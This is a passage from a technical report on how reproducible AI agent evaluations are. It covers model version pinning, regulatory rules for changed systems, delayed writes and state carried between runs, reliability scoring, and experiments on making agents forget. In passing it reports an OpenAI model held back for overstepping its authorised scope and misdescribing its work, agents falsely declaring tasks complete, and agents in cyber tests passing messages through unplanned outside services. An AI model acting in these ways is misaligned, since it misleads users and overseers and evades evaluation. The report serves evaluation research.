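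Suppose an evaluator finds on 1 August that chat-latest refuses 90% of a set of harmful requests. On 6 August, the alias switches to a different version, so the 90% no longer describes the model developers get. If a second test on 10 August gives 84%, the evaluator can't rerun the old version to check whether the model or the test conditions caused the difference. A test that runs from 5 to 7 August is worse because its score mixes results from two versions. Evaluators should report the test dates with any score for an alias and treat the score as out of date after the next update unless someone repeats the test.

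Developers can avoid much of this by pinning, which means requesting a dated snapshot such as gpt-4o-2024-11-20. They should then keep getting the same model. But OpenAI will shut that snapshot down on 14 January 2027, after which nobody outside the company can repeat a test of it through the standard API. OpenAI gave three months' notice, on 14 October 2026. It says it gives at least six months for generally available models unless safety or compliance concerns require less, and it gave no reason in the notice for the shorter period.

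A model name that looks precise may not identify a fixed version. On 6 August 2026, OpenAI put an updated GPT-5.6 Sol into ChatGPT, while its coding tool Codex and ChatGPT Work continued to use the earlier one. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the system card for the update, calls them the July and August versions. In September, OpenAI fixed an image-encoding bug in GPT-6 Sol and Luna three days after their release, and advised customers who use images to rerun their evaluations.

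Pinning the model also doesn't fix the rest of the configuration. On 30 October, OpenAI made compaction run in the background by default for agents on its hosted Agents API. Such a setting can matter a lot, as discussed in the section on ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI lists GPT-6 Astra as not supporting the "none" level of reasoning effort, but ARC Prize published a score for Astra at that level. ARC Prize may have used a configuration that ordinary customers don't have, or its "none" label may mean something else. Either possibility weakens the earlier inference from that score about what the harness preserves.

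### OpenAI's release practice since the rollback

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to block launches over problems with a model's behaviour or personality, even when its quantitative results were good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing, let volunteers try some versions early, and announce even subtle updates and describe their known limitations.

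There is some evidence that OpenAI followed through. In June 2025, it withdrew a version of o4-mini less than a week after deploying it, because automated monitoring had detected an increase in flagged content. In October 2025, the *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* compared the August and October versions of ChatGPT's default model and introduced new test sets, including one for emotional reliance. The *Deployment safety* page now lists separate safety documents for updates as well as for new models.

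The clearest case came in September 2026, when OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI was dissatisfied with how well the model stayed within its authorised scope and how it described its work to users. OpenAI had said that behavioural problems like these should be able to stop a launch. GPT-6.2 Astra replaced the model on 17 November. But the decision concerned a flagship model under intense scrutiny, so it is weaker evidence of how OpenAI handles a routine change of tone.

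OpenAI's record on routine changes is more mixed. According to its *Model Release Notes*, the company shortened the thinking time for two settings of GPT-5.2 on 10 January 2026 and unintentionally shortened it for a third, Extended. It restored that setting on 4 February, 25 days later. Anyone who tested Extended in between measured a configuration that OpenAI had not meant to release. OpenAI used the notes to announce a new personality prompt on 22 January, as it had promised, but the entries for several later updates describe improvements in tone without giving scores or limitations.

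### Version control at LinkedIn

A company that builds on someone else's model has its own release process. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) explains that a prompt may depend on the format of one model's answers, and that a search index works only with the embedding model that produced it. Ordinary software has a lockfile to record which versions belong together, but AI systems have no standard equivalent. Without one, a company can restore an old prompt without restoring the whole system it tested.

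Wang, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Self-evolving Agentic Customer Support System at LinkedIn*, describe a system that keeps versions of nearly everything except the model. An automated search generates new system prompts by combining and altering the best existing ones, and rejects any that break fixed business rules. The model and the collection of support documents stay the same while the search compares prompts.

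The documents the agent searches have versions too. Each refresh creates a new dated snapshot and moves a pointer to it, so the old documents remain available but the agent no longer searches them. Retrieval settings go through the same checks as prompts. LinkedIn runs this cycle about once a week. A candidate version must pass regression tests and then a staged rollout, and the system can return to the previous version if its safeguards fail.

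LinkedIn treats memory the same way. The agent keeps the context it needs for the current task, but nothing passes directly from one session to another. For the agent to retain a lesson, the company has to put it into a prompt, document or other versioned item and evaluate it first. This prevents the agent from confusing two customers because of an old private note, but it also means the agent can't remember a returning customer by itself.

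In a two-week A/B test, the share of product and technical questions resolved without a human rose from 33.7% with the old agent to 42.7% with the new system. The test compared complete systems, so it can't show how much version control contributed.

LinkedIn's process shares a weakness with OpenAI's. It chooses prompts by the scores of an automated judge, which matched human labels 87% of the time in one test. Over many weeks, the search could find prompts that raise the judge's scores more than they help customers. Wang and colleagues calibrate the scores against periodic human ratings, which should reduce this risk.

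LinkedIn also depends on its supplier to keep the model available. The agent runs on GPT-4o-mini, which OpenAI will remove from its own API in January. LinkedIn gets the model through Microsoft's Azure service, where the retirement date may differ, but once the model is gone from Azure, LinkedIn can't recreate the system from the A/B test with its saved prompts.

### Legal tests for a changed system

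The EU's AI Act sets out when a changed high-risk system needs a new assessment. Providers of these systems must complete a conformity assessment, which checks them against the Act's requirements on matters such as accuracy, human oversight and record-keeping. Article 43(4) requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification". Article 3(23) defines this as a change after release that was "not foreseen or planned in the initial conformity assessment" and that either affects compliance with those requirements or alters the system's intended purpose.

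Article 43(4) adds a rule for systems that "continue to learn" after release. Changes to such a system and its performance are not substantial modifications if the provider determined them at the initial assessment and included them in the technical documentation.

These duties do not apply yet. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), an amending law postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists directly, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices.

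The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) already runs a comparable scheme for medical devices. Makers of most devices cleared through its 510(k) route need a new clearance for a change that "could significantly affect the safety or effectiveness of the device" or for a major change to the intended use. Since the end of 2022, the law has exempted changes consistent with a predetermined change control plan that the FDA has authorised. Under FDA guidance, a plan should describe the modifications, include a protocol for developing and testing them, and assess their benefits and risks.

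Neither scheme would have covered the GPT-4o update, because a general chatbot is not normally a high-risk system or a medical device. But suppose a company sells software that helps nurses decide which emergency patients to see first, and that both schemes apply to it. The company adds a line to the system prompt telling the software to sound more reassuring.

In the EU, this edit is a substantial modification if the company did not foresee it in its original assessment and it affects compliance, for example by leading the software to understate serious symptoms. The company may not know whether the edit affects compliance until it has tested the new prompt. If the company foresaw edits of this kind in its original assessment, they are not substantial modifications, even though software does not count as continuing to learn when staff rewrite its prompt. The Act is not entirely clear about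 how precisely the company must have foreseen the edit.

The American threshold seems lower, since the edit need only be one that *could* significantly affect safety. The company could make the edit without a new clearance if it had an authorised plan that described such edits and the new prompt passed the plan's tests. A plan that said only "We may revise the prompt" would be too vague. One advantage is that a regulator sees the tests and pass marks before the company has a new version it wants to sell. But if the plan had no test for false reassurance, this edit could still pass, much as OpenAI's tests missed sycophancy.

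The same software might save notes about past patients and use them when advising on new ones, so its memory would grow without anyone deciding to release a new version. It is unclear whether a system with frozen weights and a growing memory "continues to learn" under the EU Act. Recital 128, which helps to interpret the Act, describes systems that continue to learn as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out", and this fits the software if its notes influence later advice. The company would be safest documenting in advance what the software may save, how large the memory may become and how performance may change. If the memory grew beyond those limits, the change would be unforeseen, and the company would have to consider whether it affected compliance.

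The FDA might regard the notes as ordinary data that the device was cleared to process, in which case adding notes would not modify the device. That view is harder to defend if the notes change how the software ranks the next patient. The agency's guidance allows plans to include automatic changes and changes that differ between hospitals, so a plan could cover the memory. The company could test the software with frozen memories of several sizes from several hospitals, and cap the memory at the largest size that passed at every hospital, since testing after every new note would be impractical.

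## Two experiments on what a reset leaves behind

A company that tests its software with frozen memories of several sizes has to load the right memory before each test and clear away the effects of the previous one. The clearing can fail because an operation from the previous test is still running, or because deleted information survives in other forms. *When Is an Agent Evaluation Over?* (Casheekar and Tangirala, August 2026) reports experiments on unfinished operations. *Forgetting Without Restarting* (Yao, Wei and colleagues, September 2026) examines what remains after a deletion.

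### When a run stops and when it is over

Evaluators usually score whatever state they find when an agent stops, and count the run as one trial. Casheekar and Tangirala, who cite incidents such as the cyber tests of July 2026, argue that this relies on two conditions that stopping does not guarantee. *Outcome finality* means that no later event can change the result that the score claims to report. *Cross-unit separation* means that no run can change another run's relevant starting conditions or result. (This report calls a run with that protection an *isolated test*.)

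An evaluation can score a final result without keeping its runs separate, or keep its runs separate without scoring a final result. Suppose an agent orders a bank transfer and stops, and the bank accepts the order but takes an hour to carry it out. If the evaluator waits an hour before scoring, the result is final, but the next run starts with less money in the account. If the evaluator instead gives every run its own account and scores immediately, the runs are separate, but the evaluator records a failure for a transfer that is about to go through.

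When a score becomes final depends on what it measures. A score for whether the transfer was visible when the agent stopped is final immediately, but a score for whether the transfer went through within 24 hours isn't final until the bank reports a result that can no longer change or the 24 hours have passed. Evaluators can therefore get a final score sooner by checking only what is visible when the agent stops, but that score is of little use to a customer who wants bills paid.

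A limit on the number of actions raises the same question. If the agent must succeed within 30 actions, the limit is part of the task. But if the evaluator simply stops watching after 30 actions, work the agent has already started may still succeed or fail. The problem is familiar in distributed systems, where a program can be idle while a message that will make it active again is still in transit.

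### A write that arrives late

Casheekar and Tangirala studied how the rules of a test affect its results by replaying fixed tool calls without running a model, which removed the agent's choices from the test. They used the task and tool structures of AgentDojo, a benchmark for tool-using agents. A small service on the same computer accepted each request to write a value and carried it out after 0, 25, 100 or 250 milliseconds. Each condition had 200 trials, 50 for each delay.

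In the test of finality, a run requested a write and stopped as soon as the service acknowledged the request. The researchers then scored the run under three rules.

| Scoring rule | Successes in 200 runs |
|---|---|
| Score immediately | 50 |
| Wait until the write has finished, then score | 200 |
| Cancel any pending write, confirm the cancellation, then score | 50 |

Immediate scoring and cancellation give the same total for different reasons. When the researchers scored immediately, they recorded 150 writes as failures, although all 150 went through moments later. Those writes did fail under cancellation, because the evaluator stopped them. Cancellation makes the result final by preventing writes that would otherwise have succeeded, so it is acceptable only if the test's rules count unfinished work as failure.

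In the separation test, run A requests a write. Run B then begins with fresh task files and sets the service's value to its own starting value. B succeeds if that value is still there at scoring.

| Condition | Pairs in which A changed B's result |
|---|---|
| A and B share the service's state | 150 of 200 |
| Separate namespaces (each run's values have their own keys) | 0 of 200 |
| Verified reset | 0 of 200 |
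| A writes nothing | 0 of 200 |
| B runs before A | 0 of 200 |

The last two conditions are controls. They confirm that A's write caused the change and that the effect ran from the earlier run to the later one.

In the 50 pairs that were unaffected under shared state, A's write had no delay. It was complete before B set its starting value, so B overwrote it. B also set its starting value in the other 150 pairs, but A's write arrived afterwards and replaced it. Checking the value straight after setting it would not have helped, because it was still correct then. The verified reset worked because it waited until A's write could no longer happen, then restored the value and checked it.

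The 75% figure is meaningful only for this set-up. A changed B in every pair with a delay and in none without, and three of the four delays were longer than zero. The researchers acknowledge that other delays could have produced any percentage, and they use the repetitions only to confirm that the timing was stable. An experienced programmer could have predicted all of these results, but testing the remedies side by side is still useful, particularly because one of them, resetting the value at the start of B, is inadequate even though it looks sufficient.

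Another remedy is to leave the connection between A and B in place and change the analysis. Grouping A and B turned 400 runs into 200 pairs. A still affected B in 150 of those pairs, but the evaluator no longer counted linked runs as separate evidence. Grouping suits a test of a continuing assistant, where the evaluator wants to measure the whole sequence. It doesn't recover the score B would have had from a clean start.

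Verified resets are practical outside a toy service. *PLCBench* (2026) tests agents on programmable logic controllers, the small computers that run industrial machinery. Before each run, its software restores the controller and the process it controls, reads the values back and checks that the controller is in the expected mode. If the check fails, the run doesn't start. The benchmark completed 240 valid runs on physical controllers this way.

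### What ten benchmarks document

Casheekar and Tangirala then looked for the same safeguards in the public papers and documentation of ten agent benchmarks. They coded a safeguard as explicit only if a source stated the rule and what it covered.

| Question | Explicit | Partial | Not reported | Not applicable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the benchmark reset state, or keep it on purpose? | 8 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
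| What happens to work still unfinished when a run stops? | 0 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| What supports scoring runs separately? | 3 | 7 | 0 | 0 |

RE-Bench, which tests agents on AI research tasks, lets them start long computations in the background. Its public sources don't cover what happens to a program still running when time is up. OSWorld, a test of operating a desktop computer, returns its virtual machine to a snapshot before every task. Its sources don't cover services outside that machine, and agents in the cyber tests passed messages through services of that kind.

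The not-applicable cases are τ-bench (the customer-service benchmark) and ToolSandbox. Their tools are ordinary program functions that finish changing the relevant state before they return, so no write can arrive late. The evaluator needs no extra work to ensure this, but only because the test has no real outside service that could be slow.

These counts describe what readers can check. They don't measure how well the benchmarks work, since a private version may contain safeguards that nobody wrote down. The researchers chose the ten benchmarks for their variety, so the proportions don't extend to benchmarks in general. One person did all the coding, and no one repeated it. Some codes are also debatable. For example, the evidence that τ-bench's runs are separate includes its reliability metric, which defines the trials as independent but doesn't show that they are. The database starts afresh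 for each run, which is better evidence, and the researchers take this from an earlier audit.

Despite these limits, the pattern is a useful warning. Readers can usually find out that a benchmark resets something, but seldom whether anything was still running at the time. The replay shows why knowing about the reset means little without that second detail.

### When two successes count as one

Carryover does particular damage to scores for reliability. A company that handles thousands of refunds wants to know whether an agent succeeds every time, so Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, introduced a measure called pass^k. It is the probability that all of k independent attempts at a task succeed, averaged over tasks. If an agent makes n attempts at a task and c of them succeed, the estimate for that task is

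C(c, k) / C(n, k),

the number of ways to choose k attempts from the successes, divided by the number of ways to choose k from all the attempts.

If an agent succeeds half the time, two independent runs will both succeed 25% of the time (0.5 × 0.5). If the second run instead always repeats the first one's result, because it inherits either finished work or broken files, both will succeed 50% of the time. The reliability score doubles even though the agent is no better at the task.

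Carryover can also push the score down. If the first successful run issues the only refund the database allows, the second run fails whenever the first succeeds, and the two never both succeed. For two runs that each succeed with probability p, and whose results have a correlation of ρ, the general formula is

pass^2 = p² + ρp(1 − p).

When p is 0.5, this gives 25% if ρ is 0, 50% if ρ is 1 and 0% if ρ is −1. An evaluator can compute the estimate in all three cases, but ρ must be 0 for it to predict how often the agent would serve two unconnected customers correctly.

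*Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) proves part of this for any number of runs. If the runs share a hidden condition, such as the state of a cache, and are otherwise independent, then pass^k is at least p^k. The shared condition also lowers the chance that at least one run succeeds, as the cached answers did in the section on caches. Suppose the success rate is 80% on half of all days and 20% on the rest. The average is 50%, but two runs on the same day both succeed with probability (0.64 + 0.04)/2, or 34%, compared with 25% if the runs were fully independent. The theorem doesn't cover the refund example, because there one run changes the other.

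The paper suggests treating a large gap between pass^k and p^k as a sign that runs are not independent. This check takes little effort and is worthwhile if the evaluator does it separately for each task. In *τ-bench*, GPT-4o solved about 61% of retail tasks on one attempt and about 25% on all of eight attempts. If every task had a 61% success rate, the figure for eight independent attempts would be 0.61⁸, or about 2%. The difference probably arises because some tasks are easier than others, rather than from carryover between runs. Averaging across tasks hides this variation and makes the runs look dependent.

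Preventing the problem is safer. *E-Bench* (2026) tests agents on tasks in real-world products. It gives each of its three attempts a fresh, isolated copy of the database and reports how often all three succeed.

### How much inherited state matters to real agents

The replay can't tell anyone how often runs affect one another in ordinary evaluations, and the evidence from elsewhere varies a great deal.

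*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) found little sign that successive runs were linked. It examined failures in the order they occurred for 19 combinations of agent and test condition. The strongest correlation between one run and the next was 0.0546. The paper also used the correlations over ten successive steps to calculate a design effect, the factor by which links between runs increase the variance of an average. The largest was 1.15, which means the error bars should be about 7% wider. This did not change any of the paper's conclusions.

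The design effect can reveal dependence between runs even when neighbouring runs are only weakly correlated, because it adds up many small correlations. In the invented example of the hundred runs, the saved note raises the success rate from 50% to 80%, yet the correlation between neighbouring runs would be only about 0.07, while the design effect would be roughly 2. This method would therefore have a fair chance of revealing such a note in a long enough series, but not a leftover file that had affected every run from the start.

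*TRACE* (2026), a paper on agents that follow a moving target, describes a case where state carried over between episodes by accident. The agent should identify its target anew in each episode, but the leftover state shifted some results by several points, enough to decide many comparisons between models. After noticing this, the researchers adopted a new convention for episode boundaries.

The largest effects come from a test that creates inherited state on purpose. In *SWE-Residual*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected 198 software projects and machines on which one agent had declared a task complete although hidden tests still failed. They gave each to another agent with the original request, without mentioning the earlier attempt. The success rates of five models were 20.6 to 53.5 percentage points lower than after a clean start on the same tasks in DeepSWE, a set of programming tasks,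 and 20.6 to 34.9 points lower in Terminal-Bench.

The leftover work looked convincing, with the median DeepSWE project already passing 98.4% of the hidden tests. Agents tended to accept this work instead of checking it against the request. Depending on the model, 58.9% to 88.2% of failed DeepSWE runs ended with exactly the same tests failing as at the start. One agent inspected the changes, ran the visible tests and submitted the project unchanged. This left 11 hidden tests failing, all of which the agent could pass from a clean start.

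These figures overstate what accidental carryover would do on average, because Li and colleagues kept only incorrect work. A leftover correct solution would raise the next agent's score. But the models' ranking on DeepSWE reversed between the clean and inherited starts, so carryover, like the choice of harness, can change which model looks best.

### An agent that never saw the item

Sometimes the operator wants to keep most of a session and remove one thing. A user may have pasted in a home address by mistake, or a monitor may detect a hostile instruction in a web page the agent read earlier. An evaluator has the same problem when a test answer gets into a memory that took weeks to build. The section on long-term memory left open whether deleting a harmful memory undoes its effects.

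Yao, Wei and colleagues count a removal as successful only if the agent then behaves like a twin agent that had the same session but never saw the item. An agent fails this test if it still acts on the item without mentioning it. It also fails if too much was removed, because the twin remembers everything else.

Deleting a stored record isn't enough because the agent has usually derived other data from it. For example, an assistant might read a home address at step 41 and plan a delivery to it at step 42. At step 43, compaction replaces the conversation with a summary saying that the user lives near the station. The plan and the summary now also contain information about where the user lives, and a search for the street name won't find the summary.

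Information about the item can also remain, less obviously, in the KV cache, because the model computed the entries for all later tokens while it could attend to the address. When the researchers removed only the item's own entries, the agents in one set of sessions still revealed the item 93% of the time. On average, the agents' actions also resembled the twin's less than if the researchers had left the cache intact, because the gap damaged the state that the model was reading.

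### Counting the steps to repeat

The argument uses the state-update rule from the first section. Yao, Wei and colleagues fix the randomness, so the old state and the new input fully determine the new state:

s_t = F(s_{t−1}, x_t)

The input x_t may be a user's message, a retrieved memory or a tool's result. The state s_t includes the conversation, summaries, plans and KV cache. An unwanted item z arrives at step τ (tau), and the session has reached step T. The twin receives the same inputs except z.

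The agent and its twin start from the same state and receive the same inputs through step τ − 1, so their states are identical up to that point and that part of the session needs no repair. At step τ the inputs differ. From then on, every step reads the whole state, so anything the agent produces might depend on z. Unless someone can prove which parts of the state the model used, none of what it produces can be certified as free of z's influence.

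The remedy is to restore the state at τ − 1 and run the remaining steps again without z. That takes

T − τ + 1

steps. If the session has 50 steps and the item arrived at step 41, the operator repeats steps 41 to 50, which is 50 − 41 + 1 = 10 steps. Running the whole session again would take 50. If the item had arrived at step 2, the operator would have to repeat 49 steps and would save almost nothing.

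The researchers also prove that no exact method can do better in the worst case if it can only read saved information or run F. The saved states match the twin's only up to τ − 1, and each run of F advances the twin by one step. The proof doesn't rule out a method that needs less computation and comes close to the twin without matching it.

The guarantee rests on three assumptions, and evaluators will often find them hard to meet:

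- The randomness is fixed. On a busy commercial service, as the section on caches explained, even temperature zero doesn't ensure this. The researchers then ask only that the agent's future behaviour have nearly the same distribution as the twin's.
- The later inputs are those the twin would have received. Suppose the agent asked "Shall I deliver to Elm Street?" and the user replied "Yes". The twin would have had to ask for an address, so the recorded reply no longer fits.
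- The agent has caused no lasting effect outside the system since step τ. Rerunning ten steps can't take back a payment or a public message.

Tests in a simulator can satisfy all three if the evaluator saves the simulated world along with the agent, but tests with open internet access cannot.

### Five ways to forget

Yao, Wei and colleagues tested several methods of forgetting on 280 sessions adapted from three existing benchmarks. In each session, a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B, read the item to be forgotten and used it in an answer, and often in a summary or plan as well. The researchers then applied one of the methods and gave the agent a new task. They also asked some of the agents six probing questions, including "what were you told to forget?".

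| Method | Item appears after one ordinary task | Item appears after any of six probes | Agent avoids a provider the user had ruled out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the memory record | 86–100% | No figure | 100% |
| Tell the agent to forget | 0–72% | 100% | 100% |
| Redact the source | 39–94% | 73–97% | 80% |
| Full reset | 0% | 0% | 32% |
| Selective replay | 0% | 0% | 32% |

The ranges cover the three benchmarks. "Full reset" means rerunning the whole session without the item, which produces the twin that the other methods are compared against. Selective replay is the ten-step method described above.

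Deleting the record left the rates identical to those of agents that had not been asked to forget anything. However, the researchers left the current session running, so the result only covers deletion partway through a conversation. If the user deleted the record and opened a new session, the old cache and conversation would no longer matter, although a saved summary might.

Telling the agent to forget an item appeared to work perfectly on one benchmark only because the task there never required the item. The six probes recovered it every time. A method that hides information without removing it could therefore pass a test that searches for the forbidden words after one ordinary question.

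The last column comes from a separate test, which measures the agent's choices instead of searching for words. The agent had learned that the user wanted to avoid a certain provider, and the user then withdrew that preference. The researchers asked the agent to choose between this provider and a nearly identical one. Agents that had never been told the preference avoided the provider 32% of the time, which is the baseline. Agents whose record of the preference had been deleted avoided it every time, without stating the reason. So did agents reset with a more thorough method, which removed the exact words from the entire transcript and rebuilt the state. The model had paraphrased the preference in its own notes, and a search for the original wording missed the paraphrase.

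Deleting the item and everything derived from it stopped the leaks. But the agent then lacked summaries and plans that its twin would have had, so it acted differently. It had to rerun the later steps to recreate those summaries and plans.

Selective replay reduces recomputation, but by less than the headline figure suggests. It recomputed 133 tokens on average, about nine times fewer than the 1,235 for a full reset. A full reset with ordinary prefix caching recomputed only 202, because it too could reuse the unchanged beginning. Selective replay's remaining advantage came from also reusing later steps that did not depend on the item. The researchers had made half of the later steps independent of it and told the software which ones they were. When none were independent, selective replay and the full reset with caching recomputed the same number of tokens.

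With matched random seeds, selective replay reproduced the full reset's output token for token in all 450 samples, as the theorem predicts. The leakage results also held for two other models of similar size. None of the three models is close to the frontier, and a stronger model might be better at following an instruction to forget.

### Forget requests in newer systems

In *Can Agents Forget When Asked?*, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested newer models in October and also got poor results. Their benchmark has 50 long, invented conversations in which users make 135 requests to forget something. They tested six memory systems and a model with the whole conversation in its prompt. After the conversation, they asked each question in a fresh session, so the current session's cache could not explain a leak.

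A request passed only if the system forgot the information, withstood several attempts to extract it, kept unrelated facts and could still learn new ones. The best result was 2 of 135 requests (1.5%). This standard is severe, because one wrong answer about an unrelated fact fails the request. The results for forgetting alone are more informative, with systems correctly reporting that the information was gone on 7.1% to 53.6% of the questions about it.

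Most of the memory systems had no way to act on a request to forget something. The simplest one stored "please forget my address" as another message, alongside the address. LangMem, which can delete, often deleted the wrong things. With GPT-5.6-Luna as its model, it kept only 20% of the unrelated facts that the researchers checked.

Xie, Wang and colleagues ran every conversation a second time with small talk in place of the forget request. A system got credit for forgetting a fact only if it could recall that fact in the second version, so that bad memory would not count as forgetting. The benchmark covers conversational memory but not caches, logs or outside services, where an agent with tools could have left more copies of the fact.

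## What a stateless reset protocol must contain

An evaluator can often discard the whole test environment and build a new one instead of hunting for every copy of a leftover fact. This works only if the rebuild replaces everything that holds state. KernelBench, a test of writing programs for graphics chips, left the correct answers in the chip's memory, where an agent's program could reach them by reading beyond its own area. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) uses this case to argue that evaluators must clear all earlier data and state before each new task.

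In this section, a stateless test starts every run from the same declared state and carries nothing over from one run to another. The agent can still keep notes and files during a run. Most of the seven steps in the protocol below have a source, but their order and combination are this report's own and untested.

| Step | What the evaluator does | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | States the claim and the unit counted | Casheekar and Tangirala |
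| 2 | Lists every place that can hold state and who controls it | Casheekar and Tangirala; the pilot check is this report's synthesis |
| 3 | Pins the configuration and hashes it | International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science for versions and settings; the wider use of hashes is synthesis |
| 4 | Ends open operations or confirms their cancellation | Casheekar and Tangirala |
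| 5 | Rebuilds from a known image, with new accounts and credentials | Zhu and colleagues for clearing state; rebuilding instead of deleting is synthesis |
| 6 | Checks the reset with a planted marker, a no-write control and a reversed order | Casheekar and Tangirala for the two controls; the marker is synthesis |
| 7 | Records what remains | Casheekar and Tangirala |

### Before the first run

The claim has to specify the outcome, the period over which it can change, the system boundary and the unit that the analysis counts. For example, an evaluator could make "bugs fixed" specific enough by defining it as the share of bugs that an agent fixes within two hours, starting from a fresh copy of the code and an empty memory store, where a fix counts if the tests pass after all the agent's processes have stopped. The unit is one run. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation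 and Science considers it best practice to preregister experiments by documenting and approving them before work with the model starts. This prevents an evaluator from choosing the unit after seeing which choice gives the better score.

The earlier table of places where tools can leave state is a start for step 2, and Casheekar and Tangirala would add queues of pending work and the agent's retained memory. The evaluator should note who can write to each place, who can read it and who can restore it. Closing a route, such as outgoing internet access, shortens the list. In a coding test without that access, Casheekar and Tangirala would accept each run as a separate unit if its container and code are isolated, its relevant processes have finished before scoring, and no later run reuses relevant state. With open internet access, nobody can list every place that might hold state, so the claim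 has to state which routes it covers.

In the cyber tests of July 2026, agents used places that the evaluators had not thought of. Evaluators can find some of these in advance by doing a few pilot runs and checking the files and network addresses that the agents touched against the list. During the real test, software can stop any run in which an agent contacts an unlisted address.

Step 3 fixes everything that should not change between runs. The network asks evaluators to store with the logs the model version, the provider, the exact version of the evaluation code and all relevant settings, and to document whether safeguards were on. If the evaluator also hashes the system prompt, tool descriptions, resource limits and disk image, anyone can check that run 200 had the same set-up as run 1. The evaluator can't hash the weights of a hosted model, because the provider supplies only a version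 name.

### Between one run and the next

An operation is over when the service carrying it out reports a final success, a final failure or a completed cancellation. It is not enough for the service to acknowledge a request to cancel. All operations have to be over before the rebuild starts, because a delayed write can undo a reset that looked correct.

Some services never give a final answer. Casheekar and Tangirala would then report the result as unresolved, unless the evaluator can show that every possible outcome leads to the same conclusion. Suppose 200 runs give 120 successes, 77 failures and 3 unresolved results. The score lies between 60% and 61.5%, so the evaluator can conclude that the agent scored higher than one at 40%, but not that it scored higher than one at 61%. The range doesn't show whether the runs were separate, since any of the three unresolved operations could still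 change a later run.

Waiting can also be dangerous. If an agent has begun to attack a real website, the evaluator should stop it at once and record that the intervention changed the outcome.

Rebuilding the environment is safer than deleting what the last run left behind, because the evaluator doesn't need to know what is there. In the forgetting experiments, information survived in summaries and plans after the original record was deleted. The disk image should be built from a written recipe, because an image saved after a pilot run may contain notes from that run. The evaluator also has to clear memory outside the disk image, as KernelBench shows, and ask whoever issued the old credentials to cancel them.

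A rebuilt environment can be clean and still not work. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which two open models attempted 79 hacking puzzles ten times each. A keyword search found signs of environment faults in 13% of one model's failed attempts and 40% of the other's. In one puzzle, the virtual machine could not find a web address that opened normally in a browser. In another, four of ten attempts failed because the prompt gave the wrong file name.

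Those percentages are rough because an agent's own slow program could also have produced one of the keywords, "Timeout". The puzzles could also still be solved by other means. But a strict reset could easily cause similar faults by removing a file or network connection that the task needs. Zhu and colleagues recommend an automatic solver that completes each task correctly. An evaluator can run it after a rebuild to confirm that the task still works, but must then discard that environment because it now contains the answer.

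### Checking that the reset worked

To test the reset, the evaluator scripts a run A that writes a different random string to every place on the list, such as a file, a memory record and an account profile. The evaluator resets everything and starts run B, then searches B's environment, everything the model receives and everything it produces for those strings. A match shows that the reset failed and identifies the place it missed. The strings should be meaningless, so that an agent that finds one has no reason to act on it.

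The search should find the strings when the evaluator deliberately skips the reset. If it misses them, a clean result after a real reset is not evidence that the reset worked. The no-write control and the reversed order, both used in the delayed-write experiment, show whether A's earlier writing changed B's result.

Another easy check is to run an agent that does nothing. Its score after a reset should match its score in an environment that no agent has used, and a higher score suggests that the reset left finished work behind. The comparison is necessary because a do-nothing agent doesn't always score zero. Zhu and colleagues found that one succeeded on 38% of the airline tasks in τ-bench, which accepts an empty response when a request is impossible.

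A marker test can miss much of the state that carries over between runs. If run A saves a note that the project's tests are slow, run B may read it and run fewer tests without any random string appearing. Compaction may paraphrase a marker, and a request counter or a deleted file leaves no text to search for. In the forgetting experiments, agents avoided a provider because of a withdrawn preference but never mentioned the preference. The search also covers only the places where the evaluator thought to plant a string.

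Detecting influence of this kind requires comparing behaviour. The evaluator can run the same tasks after a reset and in an environment that no agent has used, then compare the success rates. With 200 runs in each condition and success rates near 50%, the 95% margin of error on the difference is about 10 percentage points, so this comparison detects only large effects. Planting a preference should make the test more sensitive. The agent in run A could learn that the user likes one of two equivalent software libraries, and the evaluator would check whether later agents choose that library more often than agents never exposed to the preference.

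### How much 200 clean pairs can prove

If carryover affects a share p of all pairs of runs, the chance that n independently sampled pairs are all clean is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the upper limit for p at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. For 200 clean pairs the limit is 3/200, or 1.5%. If the true rate were higher than that, 200 clean pairs in a row would happen less than 5% of the time.

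The pairs have to be a random sample of those the claim covers, with the same kinds of task, agent and reset. The 200 clean pairs in each of Casheekar and Tangirala's protected conditions aren't a random sample, because they repeated a fixed schedule of four delays.

The formula also assumes that the check detects every case of carryover. If it detects only a share d, the limit becomes about 3/(nd), so a check that finds half the cases gives a limit of 3% instead of 1.5%. A marker test can't detect influence that leaves no marker text, so d is zero and the test gives no limit for that kind of influence.

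Even a true carryover rate of 1.5% can be too high for a long evaluation. A series of 100 runs has 99 handovers. If each has an independent 1.5% chance of carryover, the chance of at least one case is 1 − 0.985⁹⁹, or about 78%. One case may be enough to distort the score, as the saved note did in the invented example of the hundred runs. Keeping the chance for the whole series below 5% would require a rate of about 0.05% per handover, and demonstrating that by sampling would take around 5,800 clean pairs. Sampling is a good way to catch a broken reset, but most of the confidence has to come from blocking the ways state can pass between runs.

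### The open-effects record

A log of an agent's actions may show that the agent requested something but not what happened next. Casheekar and Tangirala therefore propose an open-effects record, with an entry for every operation or resource that may stay active, change later or reach another run. The table shows an invented entry with the fields they specify.

| Field | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Run and task | Run 37, bug 12 |
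| Initiating event | At 14:02, in step 58, the agent asked for a remote build of the program |
| Resource and controller | A job on a build service that the evaluator's IT department runs |
| Observation handle | Job number 8841 |
| Effect status | Cancellation requested |
| Possible transition | The job may still finish and save its output |
| Cross-run scope | Later runs can read the service's output folder |
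| Verification | At 14:10 the service still listed the job as running |
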